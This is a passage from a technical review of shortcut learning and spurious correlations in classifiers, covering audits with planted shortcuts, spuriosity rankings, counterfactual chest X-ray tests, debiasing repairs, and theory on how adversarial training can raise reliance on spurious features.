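| Remove or swap the feature | The feature predicts the label in the data, but the model does not use it |
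| Measure accuracy on real examples that lack the feature | The effect comes from the editing and causes no mistakes on real inputs |

None of these tests can determine whether a feature is spurious, because that depends on what the label means. Methods that don't use human judgement must instead make an assumption about the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes one such assumption, that the dataset contains a small group of examples without the shortcut.

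### Planted shortcuts and random controls

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In one version, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray from the pre-puberty age group. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background. To check whether the network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag, stripes or blur to images it had placed in other classes, and counted how often its prediction switched to the shortcut's class. They classed a network as spurious if this rate was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every planted signal.

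The researchers used these networks to test heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation method, but not attacks. When they knew what to look for, heatmaps could find the tag and the stripes but did less well with the blur. Heatmaps also highlighted the planted signal in normal networks, which did not use it. In a study with 200 people, none of the methods helped participants who did not know what the shortcut might be.

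The same trial works for an attack-based probe. The planted feature should resemble the suspected one, since a probe that finds a small tag may still miss a blur. The person reading the output should not know what the planted feature is, and some networks should have no planted shortcut.

The random control is needed because an attack looks for the most damaging change available, so its effect means little unless random changes of the same size fail to do similar damage. The control should also involve the same kind of change. Alavi tested suspected shortcuts by editing images and measuring how far the classifier's scores moved. The test was also tried on 30 placebos, which were edits that performed the same operation without changing the suspected shortcut, such as replacing one background with another of the same type. With simple pixel changes as the control, the test wrongly confirmed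 10 of them. When Alavi used placebos as the control instead, the false confirmations disappeared and all the initial findings held. Alavi made this correction after the fact, but it is easy to copy. For the metal token, a placebo could swap one token for another from the same hospital.

### Other networks and direct edits

Repeating the test with new random seeds shows whether a difference between architectures is due to chance. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT reliably used three patterns associated with contradiction that RoBERTa did not use, and this difference held for all three seeds. Even if a second architecture does not learn a shortcut, the dataset may still contain it, and the next model trained on that data may learn it.

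Ravuru and Srivastava measure a model's reliance on a pattern directly, by editing the text to remove it. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. When a text contained several suspected patterns, the edit removed them all together, so the resulting fall in the label's probability is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them.

Recording the model's scores is also better than counting changed predictions. Alavi trained networks on images with eight planted shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely altered a prediction because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, while one based on score changes found all eight shortcuts.

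### Spuriosity rankings

The last test needs real examples without the feature, and a dataset usually contains some already. *Spuriosity Rankings* finds them by sorting each class according to how strongly its spurious features appear. It builds on Singla and Feizi's method, in which people label the neurons of an adversarially trained network as core or spurious for each class. The spuriosity of an image x for class c is

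average over i in S(c) of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

S(c) is the set of neurons labelled spurious for that class, and rᵢ(x) is the output of neuron i. The mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ are computed over the images in the class, so each neuron counts equally. The labels must be class-specific because the same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, a neuron that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". For otters, the highest-ranked images show the animals in water and the lowest-ranked show them on land.

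The spurious gap is the difference in accuracy between the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images of each class. On the 357 ImageNet classes with at least one spurious neuron, all 89 models tested were less accurate on the low-ranked images, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points.

The gaps varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between models, and the pattern of gaps across classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The researchers concluded that the bias depends more on the training data than on the training method. However, a gap can also arise because images without the cue are harder for other reasons. For instance, an otter on land might be further from the camera. Editing the water directly would help separate the two explanations.

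The researchers repaired the models by retraining only the last layer on the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes, stopping once the gap fell below 5%. Across five models of different designs, this reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining took minutes on one graphics processor. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap, nor did retraining on images the model had misclassified. The gap shrank partly because the model retrained on low-ranked images did worse on high-ranked images than the one retrained on random images.

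In 15.7% of the classes, the gap was negative, so models were less accurate when the spurious feature was present. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower for high-ranked images, which show a lot of the car. The body of a car is spurious for "car wheel" but core for several other ImageNet classes, so models predict one of those classes instead. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-ranked validation images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked. The right repair for these images is to crop or relabel them.

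The method does not require adversarial training on every new dataset. For smaller datasets, the researchers kept a robust ImageNet network fixed and trained only a new last layer. In a set of celebrity photographs where hair colour was known to be linked to gender, this revealed that hair colour was also linked to skin colour.

### A paired audit of chest X-rays

Real images without the shortcut may be too rare to give a reliable accuracy figure. An alternative is to generate a counterfactual of each test image, in which only the suspected feature differs, and compare the model's predictions for the two. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, September 2026) reports such an audit for the diagnosis of effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The suspected shortcut was the view. The X-ray beam passes from back to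 front in a PA view, usually with the patient standing, and from front to back in an AP view, often because the patient cannot stand.

The image generator converts an X-ray into a pattern of noise, given the patient's age, sex and diagnosis and the view of the X-ray. It then changes the view and rebuilds the image from the same noise. Reusing the noise is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy.

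Xing and colleagues sampled the NIH X-rays to create ten levels of correlation between view and effusion. At the lowest level, 17.9% of PA images and 9.9% of AP images showed effusion, compared with 81.0% and 0.6% at the highest. They trained a classifier at each level and measured how often its diagnosis changed when the view did. This rate rose from 11% to 47%, and its rank correlation with the level of bias was 0.94. As a control, they flipped, slightly shifted or recoloured the original images, and the diagnosis changed about as often at every level.

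The AUC on real images was between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers. It fell somewhat as the bias grew, but a hospital with only one classifier would have no unbiased version for comparison. The test images had the same kind of bias as the training images, so the AUC could not reveal the shortcut.

The generator also makes mistakes. In a separate evaluation, the generating method changed the view in more than 99% of images, but an independent classifier's prediction matched the original effusion label in only about 73%. Some of the mismatches are classifier errors, and others probably come from unintended changes to the lungs. The rise from 11% to 47% is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than any single rate.

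In a second experiment, the researchers doubled the size of the training set by adding counterfactuals with the opposite view. They compared this with doubling it by duplicating the rare combinations of view and diagnosis, or by using ordinary random alterations such as cropping and rotation. The middle columns give the percentage of diagnoses that changed with the view.

| Added training images | Lowest bias | Medium bias | Highest bias | AUC on real images, highest bias |
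|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 25.3 | 59.3 | 0.703 |
| Duplicates of rare combinations | 21.4 | 30.7 | 46.8 | 0.734 |
| Randomly altered copies | 8.8 | 26.3 | 65.5 | 0.714 |
| Counterfactuals | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 0.712 |

The 59.3% differs from the 47% in the audit because it comes from a separate experiment, and it varied widely between training runs. Counterfactuals kept the rate close to its unbiased level at every setting. The researchers used different versions of the generator for training and for the audit, so that a classifier could not pass the audit just by learning one version's artifacts. Both versions still come from the same method and may share some faults. Duplicating rare images did better than counterfactuals at reducing the difference in AUC between the two views. At the highest bias, duplication reduced it from 0.084 to 0.030, while counterfactuals reduced it to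 0.071.

### Choosing a repair

Correcting the data collection is a suitable repair when the collection created the correlation and someone can still gather or resample the data. When Zech and colleagues balanced their data so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, their network did about as well on images from Indiana as on held-out images.

Removing the feature suits marks that are separable from the object, such as a token in the corner of an X-ray. A lens removes such marks from the input, while SpuFix subtracts the feature's contribution from the class score. Erasing a feature from inside the network can remove too much. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT's representation associated with the nine patterns it relied on, accuracy on the ordinary inference test fell by about 15 points.

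Reweighting gives more influence to examples that break the correlation. It needs no new data if the dataset already contains enough of these examples, but the best version depends on the task. Ravuru and Srivastava used their patterns to sort examples into groups automatically. On a dataset of toxic comments, retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, in line with the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups. The same retraining did not help on language inference. A different method reweights the examples and trains BERT alongside a small model that sees only the suspected patterns. It raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a language inference test in which word overlap is misleading.

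Retraining the last layer also works only if the earlier layers represent the core feature. Alavi retrained the last layer on edited images that broke the shortcuts. This gave 95.7% worst-group accuracy for a pretrained network on photographs of birds, but only 19.0% for a network trained from scratch on cats and dogs with four planted patterns, because that network had never learned to recognise the animals well.

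The cat and dog data contained almost no images in which all four patterns were misleading. Three methods that used group labels reached worst-group accuracies of 0.2%, 34.4% and 43.6%, while training the whole network on edited images reached 71.3%. When counterexamples are this scarce, it is better to add some by collecting them, pasting objects onto new backgrounds or generating counterfactuals.

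### Attacking a deliberately biased model

An adversarial attack can supply the missing examples if it targets the right model. Lim, Kim and colleagues, in *BiasAdv*, train two networks. The first is a helper that they deliberately make biased, using a loss that favours whatever is easiest to learn. The second is the main model, which is supposed to avoid the shortcut. For each training image x with label y, they search for a small perturbation that maximises

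L_helper(x′, y) − λ·L_main(x′, y)

The first term makes the helper fail. The second keeps the main model's answer correct, so that the attack does not damage core features. If the helper relies on the shortcut and the main model does not, the easiest way to satisfy both terms is to change the shortcut. The altered image keeps its original label and joins the main model's training data. Nobody has to name the shortcut or mark which images contain it.

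This objective resembles Nakkiran's, which also fools one network while keeping others correct. Nakkiran's perturbations carried no useful information about the data, and BiasAdv could fail in the same way if it exploited quirks of the helper's parameters. Lim and colleagues' comparisons suggest it does more than that. The researchers used photographs of faces labelled "young" or "old", in which gender matched the age label in 99.5% of the training images. The table gives percentage accuracy over all test images and over "conflicting" ones, in which gender points to the wrong age. LfF (Learning from Failure), an existing method, uses a biased helper to reweight the training images.

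| Extra training images | Ordinary training, all | Ordinary training, conflicting | LfF, all | LfF, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 54.1 | 75.2 | 63.0 |
| Random noise | 77.2 | 55.0 | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| Attacks on the main model | 75.1 | 50.7 | 79.4 | 60.8 |
| Attacks on the helper, λ = 0 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 81.1 | 66.1 |
| BiasAdv | 78.7 | 57.7 | 82.0 | 72.4 |

Attacking the main model, a form of adversarial training, lowered accuracy on conflicting images in both settings, while attacking the helper raised it. The perturbations were almost invisible, so the altered photographs still looked like the same people, but they lay close to real conflicting images in the main model's internal representation.

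The gains elsewhere were smaller or less certain. On CIFAR-10 images with added textures, where 0.5% of the training images broke the correlation, BiasAdv raised LfF's accuracy from 28.8% to 36.8%. The paper's headline gain of 22.8% is relative to the 30.0% reached by the best earlier method. On photographs of cats and dogs whose indoor or outdoor setting usually matched the animal, BiasAdv raised LfF's worst-group accuracy from 62.7% to 64.4% when 12% of the images broke the correlation. When only 1% did, the gain was 0.7 points, well within the noise.

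### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

Most of these repairs target one shortcut at a time, but a dataset can contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. Each image shows an urban car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a truck. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. Both fail to match in only 0.25% of them.

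The table shows how many points accuracy falls when one or both shortcuts are misleading, compared with accuracy on images with the same mix as the training data. GroupDRO gives more weight to the group with the highest loss and requires labels for the shortcut. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another.

| Training method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
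|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With labels for only one shortcut, GroupDRO reduced that shortcut's effect but more than doubled the other's. Methods that infer the labels from an undertrained network also had this problem. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time, so the inferred labels mostly reflected the background, and the methods increased reliance on the object. After two passes, the network relied less on the background and more on the object, and two of the methods increased reliance on the background.

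Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Their test set, ImageNet-W, adds a similar watermark to every validation image. The added watermark reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% and made it predict "carton" far more often. It affected every model they tested, including CLIP, whose training data also contain watermarked cartons.

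On ImageNet, the evidence that one repair strengthens another shortcut is weaker than on UrbanCars. Training on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. The overall drop in accuracy caused by the watermark barely changed, from 25.4 to 25.9 points.

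The researchers' own solution, the Last Layer Ensemble, keeps one shared network and trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, such as a new background, plus one for unaltered images. Another classifier estimates which alteration an image contains and weights the last layers accordingly. On ImageNet, the method reduced the accuracy lost to the watermark from 25.4 to 6.2 points, while overall accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.3%. It also reduced reliance on texture and background. The method requires knowing all the shortcuts in advance and having a way to alter each one, so it has to come after a probe.

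### Partial coverage and imperfect validators

Alavi's paper, from November 2026, explains why fixing one shortcut can hurt some images and still help the worst group. It analyses a linear classifier with one core feature and several shortcuts. If a feature agrees with the label with probability p in training, its salience is s = log(p/(1 − p)). Training on edits that randomise a shortcut "covers" it and removes it from the decision. For images whose core feature is intact, the classifier is right when this margin is positive:

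s_core + (sum of s over uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label) − (sum of s over uncovered shortcuts that disagree)

Suppose that the core feature has a salience of 2.5, the background 3 and a watermark 2. These correspond to agreement rates of about 92%, 95% and 88%. The margins are then:

| Images | No repair | Watermark covered | Background covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background is misleading | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
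| Only the watermark is misleading | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are misleading | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the repair, the watermark and the core feature together outweighed a misleading background in the first group. With the watermark covered, the classifier gets that group wrong, even though the worst margin has risen from −2.5 to −0.5. Covering the background instead makes the classifier get every group right. In this model, covering another shortcut can never lower worst-group accuracy, and it is most efficient to start with the most salient one.

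Alavi tested repairs on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Covering the background raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. A repair can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on which group someone checks, and Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every group.

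The edits themselves can also be wrong. An automatic validator may accept an edit that has replaced the bird as well as the background, and the image then teaches the model that the bird does not matter. For balanced classes, the linear model tolerates a share of such errors up to

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

where p is the core feature's agreement rate, R is the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts and σ is the logistic function, which converts a salience back into a probability. With the background covered in the example above, δ* is about 5%. With both shortcuts covered, it is 50%, because no shortcut remains to compete with the weakened core feature.

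In the bird experiment, when only the background was covered, the repair was undone if 5% of the edits were bad. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, which is lower than with ordinary training. The formula had predicted that the repair would tolerate 10% bad edits. After seeing this failure, Alavi corrected the formula for the unequal sizes of the two classes, which lowered the prediction to 3%. On the cat and dog images, accuracy declined gradually as errors increased, without the sharp threshold of the linear model.

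A small manual check can catch the worst edits. Alavi's procedure, PEEL, has a person inspect a random sample of accepted edits of each type and discards any type with too many errors. In the bird experiment, all 50 sampled edits of one type had replaced the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the check and 85.6% without it.

Those results used exact edits, which were possible because Alavi had assembled the images from separate birds and backgrounds. When an image generator made the edits, worst-group accuracy on the same birds was 78.9%. The generator rarely damaged the bird, but across the datasets with known backgrounds, only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other.

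## Why adversarial training can increase reliance on shortcuts

Adversarial training can be used without knowing which features are unreliable, but it may not stop a model from relying on them. In the earlier example with three features, it left a misleading background in place and even rewarded its use. Moayeri and colleagues studied how general this effect is. They proved a theorem about linear models, tested it on image networks, and concluded that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features.

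### The adversarial loss of a linear model

The theorem concerns regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. The true value is

Y = ⟨X, θ_opt⟩ + W

X is a list of core and spurious features with a joint normal distribution. The brackets mean the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. W is random noise with standard deviation σ_w. The true weights θ_opt are zero for every spurious feature, so ordinary training with unlimited data gives them no weight, even if they correlate with core features.

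Adversarial training minimises the average squared error after an attacker has changed the features by up to ε, measured in some norm ℓp. Against a model with weights θ, the worst change always pushes the prediction further from the true value, and it moves the prediction by exactly ε·‖θ‖q. This "dual norm" measures the size of the weights, and q depends on the attacker's norm through 1/p + 1/q = 1:

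- For an **ℓ1 attack**, ‖θ‖q is the largest single weight, ignoring signs.
- For an **ℓ2 attack**, it is the ordinary length of the list of weights.
- For an **ℓ∞ attack**, it is the sum of all the weights, ignoring signs.

Without an attack, the model's error is normally distributed. If its standard deviation is σ, its average size is c1·σ. Adding the attack's effect, squaring and averaging gives

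adversarial loss = c2·σ² + (c1·σ + ε·‖θ‖q)²

Here c1 = √(2/π), about 0.798, and c2 = 1 − c1², about 0.363. The clean squared error is σ² = (θ − θ_opt)ᵀΣ(θ − θ_opt) + σ_w², where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features.

The loss therefore depends on the clean error and the dual norm of the weights. Weights with a somewhat larger clean error can have a lower loss if their dual norm is small enough. Moayeri and colleagues also prove that the loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the best weights include spurious features, the cause is the training objective, not a failure to find better weights.

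The result can be explained as a game between the model and the attacker. If the model uses only core features, the attacker can use the whole perturbation budget on them and leave the spurious features unchanged. This gives spurious features an advantage that they lack in ordinary training. Once the model puts some weight on spurious features too, an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker has to spread the budget over more features and can change each one less.

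### A worked example

In one example, a core feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The true weights are (1, 0), the label noise σ_w is 0.1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

A model with weights (0.95, 0) uses only the core feature. Its clean squared error is 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0125. The attacker changes the core feature by the full 0.5, which moves the prediction by 0.475. The adversarial loss is about 0.323.

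A model with weights (0.6, 0.35) uses both features. Its clean squared error is 0.4² + 0.35² − 2 × 0.4 × 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.1² = 0.0405, about three times as large. But the strongest attack now changes the core feature by 0.43 and the spurious one by 0.25, which moves the prediction by only 0.347. The adversarial loss falls to about 0.273, so adversarial training favours this model.

If the correlation vanishes in a new setting, the second model's clean squared error rises from about 0.04 to 0.29, while the first model's stays at about 0.013.

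Neither pair of weights is exactly optimal. The lowest adversarial loss, about 0.264, occurs at weights near (0.69, 0.25), and no model that uses only the core feature gets below about 0.32. When the correlation vanishes, the optimal model's clean squared error rises from about 0.03 to 0.17. This increase is smaller than in the example but still large.

Moayeri and colleagues computed the optimal weights for a model with two core and three spurious features, and measured reliance on the spurious features as their share of the total squared weight. This share rose with the attack budget under both ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ1 attacks with a large budget, it levelled off at three fifths, the proportion of features that were spurious. This is because an ℓ1 attack penalises only the largest weight, so the best defence is to make all the weights equal.

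### Why the ℓ∞ norm behaves differently

An ℓ∞ attack can change all the features at once, so using more of them does not weaken it. The dual norm is now the sum of the weights. Moving weight from the core feature to an equally large spurious one keeps that sum the same but increases the clean error.

The result changes when the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, the model needs only a third of the weight to get the same effect, so a change of ε in the feature shifts the model's output only a third as much. The table applies the formula to the two models above.

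| Condition | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| No attack, correlation gone | 0.013 | 0.293 |
| ℓ1 attack | 0.323 | 0.227 |
| ℓ2 attack | 0.323 | 0.273 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| ℓ∞ attack, spurious feature three times as large | 0.323 | 0.284 |

In this example, ℓ∞ training begins to use the spurious feature once its scale is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times that of the core feature. ℓ2 training has no such threshold, because a small weight on a second feature adds almost nothing to the length of the weight vector. Any correlation between the spurious feature and the label therefore leads to at least a little reliance on it.

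The hospital's metal token meets the condition for ℓ∞ training, because a budget of 8/255 is too small to hide it but can alter or hide much fainter signs of disease. By this reasoning, training a pneumonia classifier against ℓ∞ attacks could make it rely more on the token, though Moayeri and colleagues tested photographs, not X-rays.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) supports the distinction between norms. It shows that ℓ2 adversarial training closely resembles ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and tends to share weight among correlated features. Training against ℓ∞ attacks resembles the Lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to zero. On medical records of 442 diabetes patients, the weights from ℓ∞ training were almost indistinguishable from the Lasso's.

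When a model concentrates weight on fewer features, those features may not be core. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Inequality phenomenon in ℓ∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats* that a few features dominate the predictions of models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. If one of them is a large spurious feature, the model could depend on it heavily.

### Foregrounds and backgrounds

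An earlier experiment had prompted the theorem. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with masks that outline each object. They added random noise to either the object or the background and measured accuracy in each case. If a_fg is accuracy with a noisy foreground, a_bg is accuracy with a noisy background and ā is the average of the two, then relative foreground sensitivity is

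RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2·min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a model with that average accuracy, so RFS can compare models that tolerate noise well with models that do not. For example, accuracies of 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy foreground give an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A negative value means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise in the foreground.

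The researchers kept each network fixed and trained a new last layer for the ten classes, after which every model exceeded 90% accuracy on clean images. ResNets trained against ℓ2 attacks had the lowest RFS of the model groups compared, much lower than that of ordinary ResNets. They were also one of the two groups that lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced backgrounds with plain grey. Heatmaps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree for all the models, so they did not show this difference.

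Given this result, researchers who use robust networks to find features that people can name may be misled into focusing on a background that an ordinary network uses much less.

### Tests on twenty robust networks

To test the theorem more widely, Moayeri and colleagues used twenty public networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against PGD attacks. The networks were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, each architecture trained with five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

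The first comparison used two sets of unusual images. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to whole images, affecting both object and background. ObjectNet contains photographs that workers took of household objects in their homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary images, so the researchers divided each network's accuracy on the unusual images by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was roughly the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, but lower for the robust ones on ObjectNet.

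They took this as evidence that adversarial training does extra harm only where spurious correlations break. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of backgrounds, because turning a chair upside down also changes how the chair looks. Part of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet may therefore come from models recognising core features less well.

ImageNet-9 tests reliance on backgrounds more directly. It groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background from the same class or a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two versions. Both versions involve pasting, so visual artifacts from pasting should not cause the gap. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger gap than the ordinary network of the same architecture, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. The ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget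 of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. These percentages are relative to each network's accuracy on same-class backgrounds.

For Waterbirds, the researchers kept each network fixed and trained a new last layer on photographs in which 95% of the birds appeared on their usual background. They compared accuracy on birds with usual and unusual backgrounds. All ten ℓ2-trained networks had a wider accuracy gap than the ordinary network, as did six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. On both datasets, the gaps grew almost steadily with the budget.

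The table summarises the comparisons with ordinary networks. One of them is a noise test on Salient ImageNet-1M, a larger version of Singla and Feizi's dataset, which marks core and spurious regions in images.

| Test | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on objects and backgrounds (RIVAL10) | More sensitive to backgrounds | More sensitive to backgrounds |
| Noise on core and spurious regions (Salient ImageNet-1M) | More sensitive to spurious regions | No such effect |
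| Background gap (ImageNet-9) | Larger in 9 of 10 | Larger in 5 of 10 |
| Gap between usual and unusual backgrounds (Waterbirds) | Larger in 10 of 10 | Larger in 6 of 10 |

The ℓ2 results are consistent, but the twenty networks are not independent tests. Each setting had only one network, and networks with neighbouring budgets shared an architecture and a training recipe. Ten more networks with a wider ResNet-50 showed the same general pattern, as did one ℓ2-trained network from each of five other architectures. All of these networks are convolutional, so the tests do not cover vision transformers. Most of the evidence also concerns backgrounds, which are only one kind of spurious feature.

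The budget's effect is also less certain. In the twenty-network study, RFS fell as the ℓ2 budget rose, whereas Moayeri, Pope and colleagues had found that the budget made little difference.

Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains why ℓ∞ training had different effects on the two noise tests. With a thousand classes, many backgrounds look alike, so a small change may make a background suggest the wrong class. The spurious features then have a small scale, and the theorem predicts that ℓ∞ training will not favour them. RIVAL10 has only ten classes, with more distinct backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020), which introduced ImageNet-9, found that training ordinary models on finer classes reduced the background gap by at most 2.3%. The number of classes therefore probably matters, but its direct effect seems small.

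Even where the gaps are clear, they do not confirm the theorem's mechanism. A robust network may spread its weight over more features, which dilutes the attack. Or it may have stopped using fine details of plumage or fur, because small perturbations can disrupt them, and have little left to use except the background. Both explanations predict a wider gap when the background is misleading, so these tests cannot distinguish between them.

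### A shortcut can raise robust accuracy

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether adversarial training increases reliance on a spurious feature, and also whether a spurious feature makes an ordinarily trained network harder to attack.

They added a colour cue to CIFAR-10 by making most images from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener. In the strongest version, 95% of images had the expected colour. In a control version, the two colours were equally common in both groups, so the cue carried no information. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version without any attacks, then attacked each trained model on test images with the same mix of colours.

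The network's accuracy under attack rose with the strength of the cue. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest cues was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. Changing the images' brightness instead of their colour gave a similar result.

This happens because the cue is too large for the attack to remove. The cue raised one colour channel by 0.25 of the brightness range, or about 64 of 255 levels, while the attack can change each pixel by at most 8 levels. The attack can make the object harder to recognise by disrupting its finer details, but the network can still use the cue to identify which group of five classes the image belongs to.

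Backgrounds had a similar effect. Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned each network on one of the two versions of ImageNet-9 and attacked it on test images from the same version. Networks that could use the background as a cue were more accurate with and without an attack, and the advantage was nearly always larger under attack.

Robust accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a dataset is clean. If a developer removes a large shortcut from the training and test data, robust accuracy can fall even though the model has become more reliable. A developer who chooses between two datasets by robust accuracy alone may choose the one with the shortcut.

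### Later findings and contrary cases

*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides partial outside support. It used an image generator to edit the backgrounds of animal photographs and the size, position and direction of the animals. Making backgrounds more complex lowered accuracy by 9.23% on average across the models tested. The robust models tested included adversarially trained ones, and some of the robust models were less resistant to the edits than ordinary models. But a cluttered background can make an animal harder to see without suggesting another class, so this test measures reliance on shortcuts less directly than ImageNet-9 does.

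Object size can also affect such comparisons. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) pasted objects of different sizes onto backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. With a large object in the centre, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 65.9% on the original background and 46.6% on a random one. With an object half as wide and half as high, the scores were 38.6% and 8.7%. They cite Moayeri and colleagues' result but did not repeat the test on robust models. A future comparison would need to control for object size, because a robust network that struggles with small objects could appear to have a special preference for backgrounds.

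The most direct follow-up is a theoretical study by Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They studied a classifier with one core and one spurious feature. Each feature has its own value of μ and forms two clusters, centred at +μ and −μ. The core feature is always in the cluster that matches the label, and the spurious one is with probability ζ. To make the mathematics tractable, they trained one classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the training data once, and trained a second classifier on the result. They then compared the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature carried no information.

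ℓ2 perturbations generally lowered accuracy on this test. The effect of ℓ∞ perturbations depended on the data. Accuracy fell when the correlation was strong and the spurious clusters were easier to separate than the core ones. It rose over a wide range of settings when the correlation was moderate, and it also rose when the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. Experiments on synthetic data gave similar results, including those with standard adversarial training, which generates new perturbations at every step.

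A rough calculation shows how ℓ∞ adversarial training can either reduce or increase reliance on the spurious feature. If both features have μ = 1 and ζ is 0.7, the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the label and the spurious one averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An attack that subtracts 0.1 from both removes 10% of the core signal but 25% of the spurious one, so training on the attacked data favours relying less on the spurious feature. If ζ is instead 0.95 and the spurious feature's μ is 2, its average is 1.8. The same attack then removes less than 6% of the spurious signal but still 10% of the core one, which favours the spurious feature.

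This model also helps explain why ℓ∞ training sometimes reduced reliance on backgrounds, a question Moayeri and colleagues left open. In their theorem, ordinary training gives spurious features no weight, so adversarial training can only increase that weight or leave it at zero. In Wang and colleagues' model, the core feature is a noisy signal of the label, and ordinary training already uses the spurious feature to supplement it, so adversarial training can reduce that reliance. The pneumonia data fit this second assumption better. However, Wang and colleagues used only synthetic data, because separability is hard to measure in real images, and their theoretical results are for a very small budget of 0.01.

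Adversarial training has a clearer benefit when the spurious pattern is small enough to fit within the budget. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who slightly alters the training images, without changing their labels, so that a model trained on them does badly on clean images. If no image moves by more than ε, each original image lies within ε of its altered copy. Adversarial training with budget ε minimises the worst-case loss within that distance of each altered image, so the model's average loss on the original data cannot exceed its adversarial loss on the altered data.

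In Tao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and other image datasets, adversarial training recovered much of the accuracy lost to such alterations. They also analysed a linear model with one robust feature and many weak ones. The best robust classifier ignored the weak features if the attacker had reversed them, and still used them, but less than an ordinary classifier did, if the attacker had strengthened them.

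The guarantee fails when the change to the data is larger than the defender's budget. A colour shift of 64 brightness levels or a swapped background is far larger than the usual budgets, so adversarial training can suppress a faint planted pattern and still make a model rely more on an obvious shortcut in the same dataset.

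## What adversarial training costs in clean accuracy

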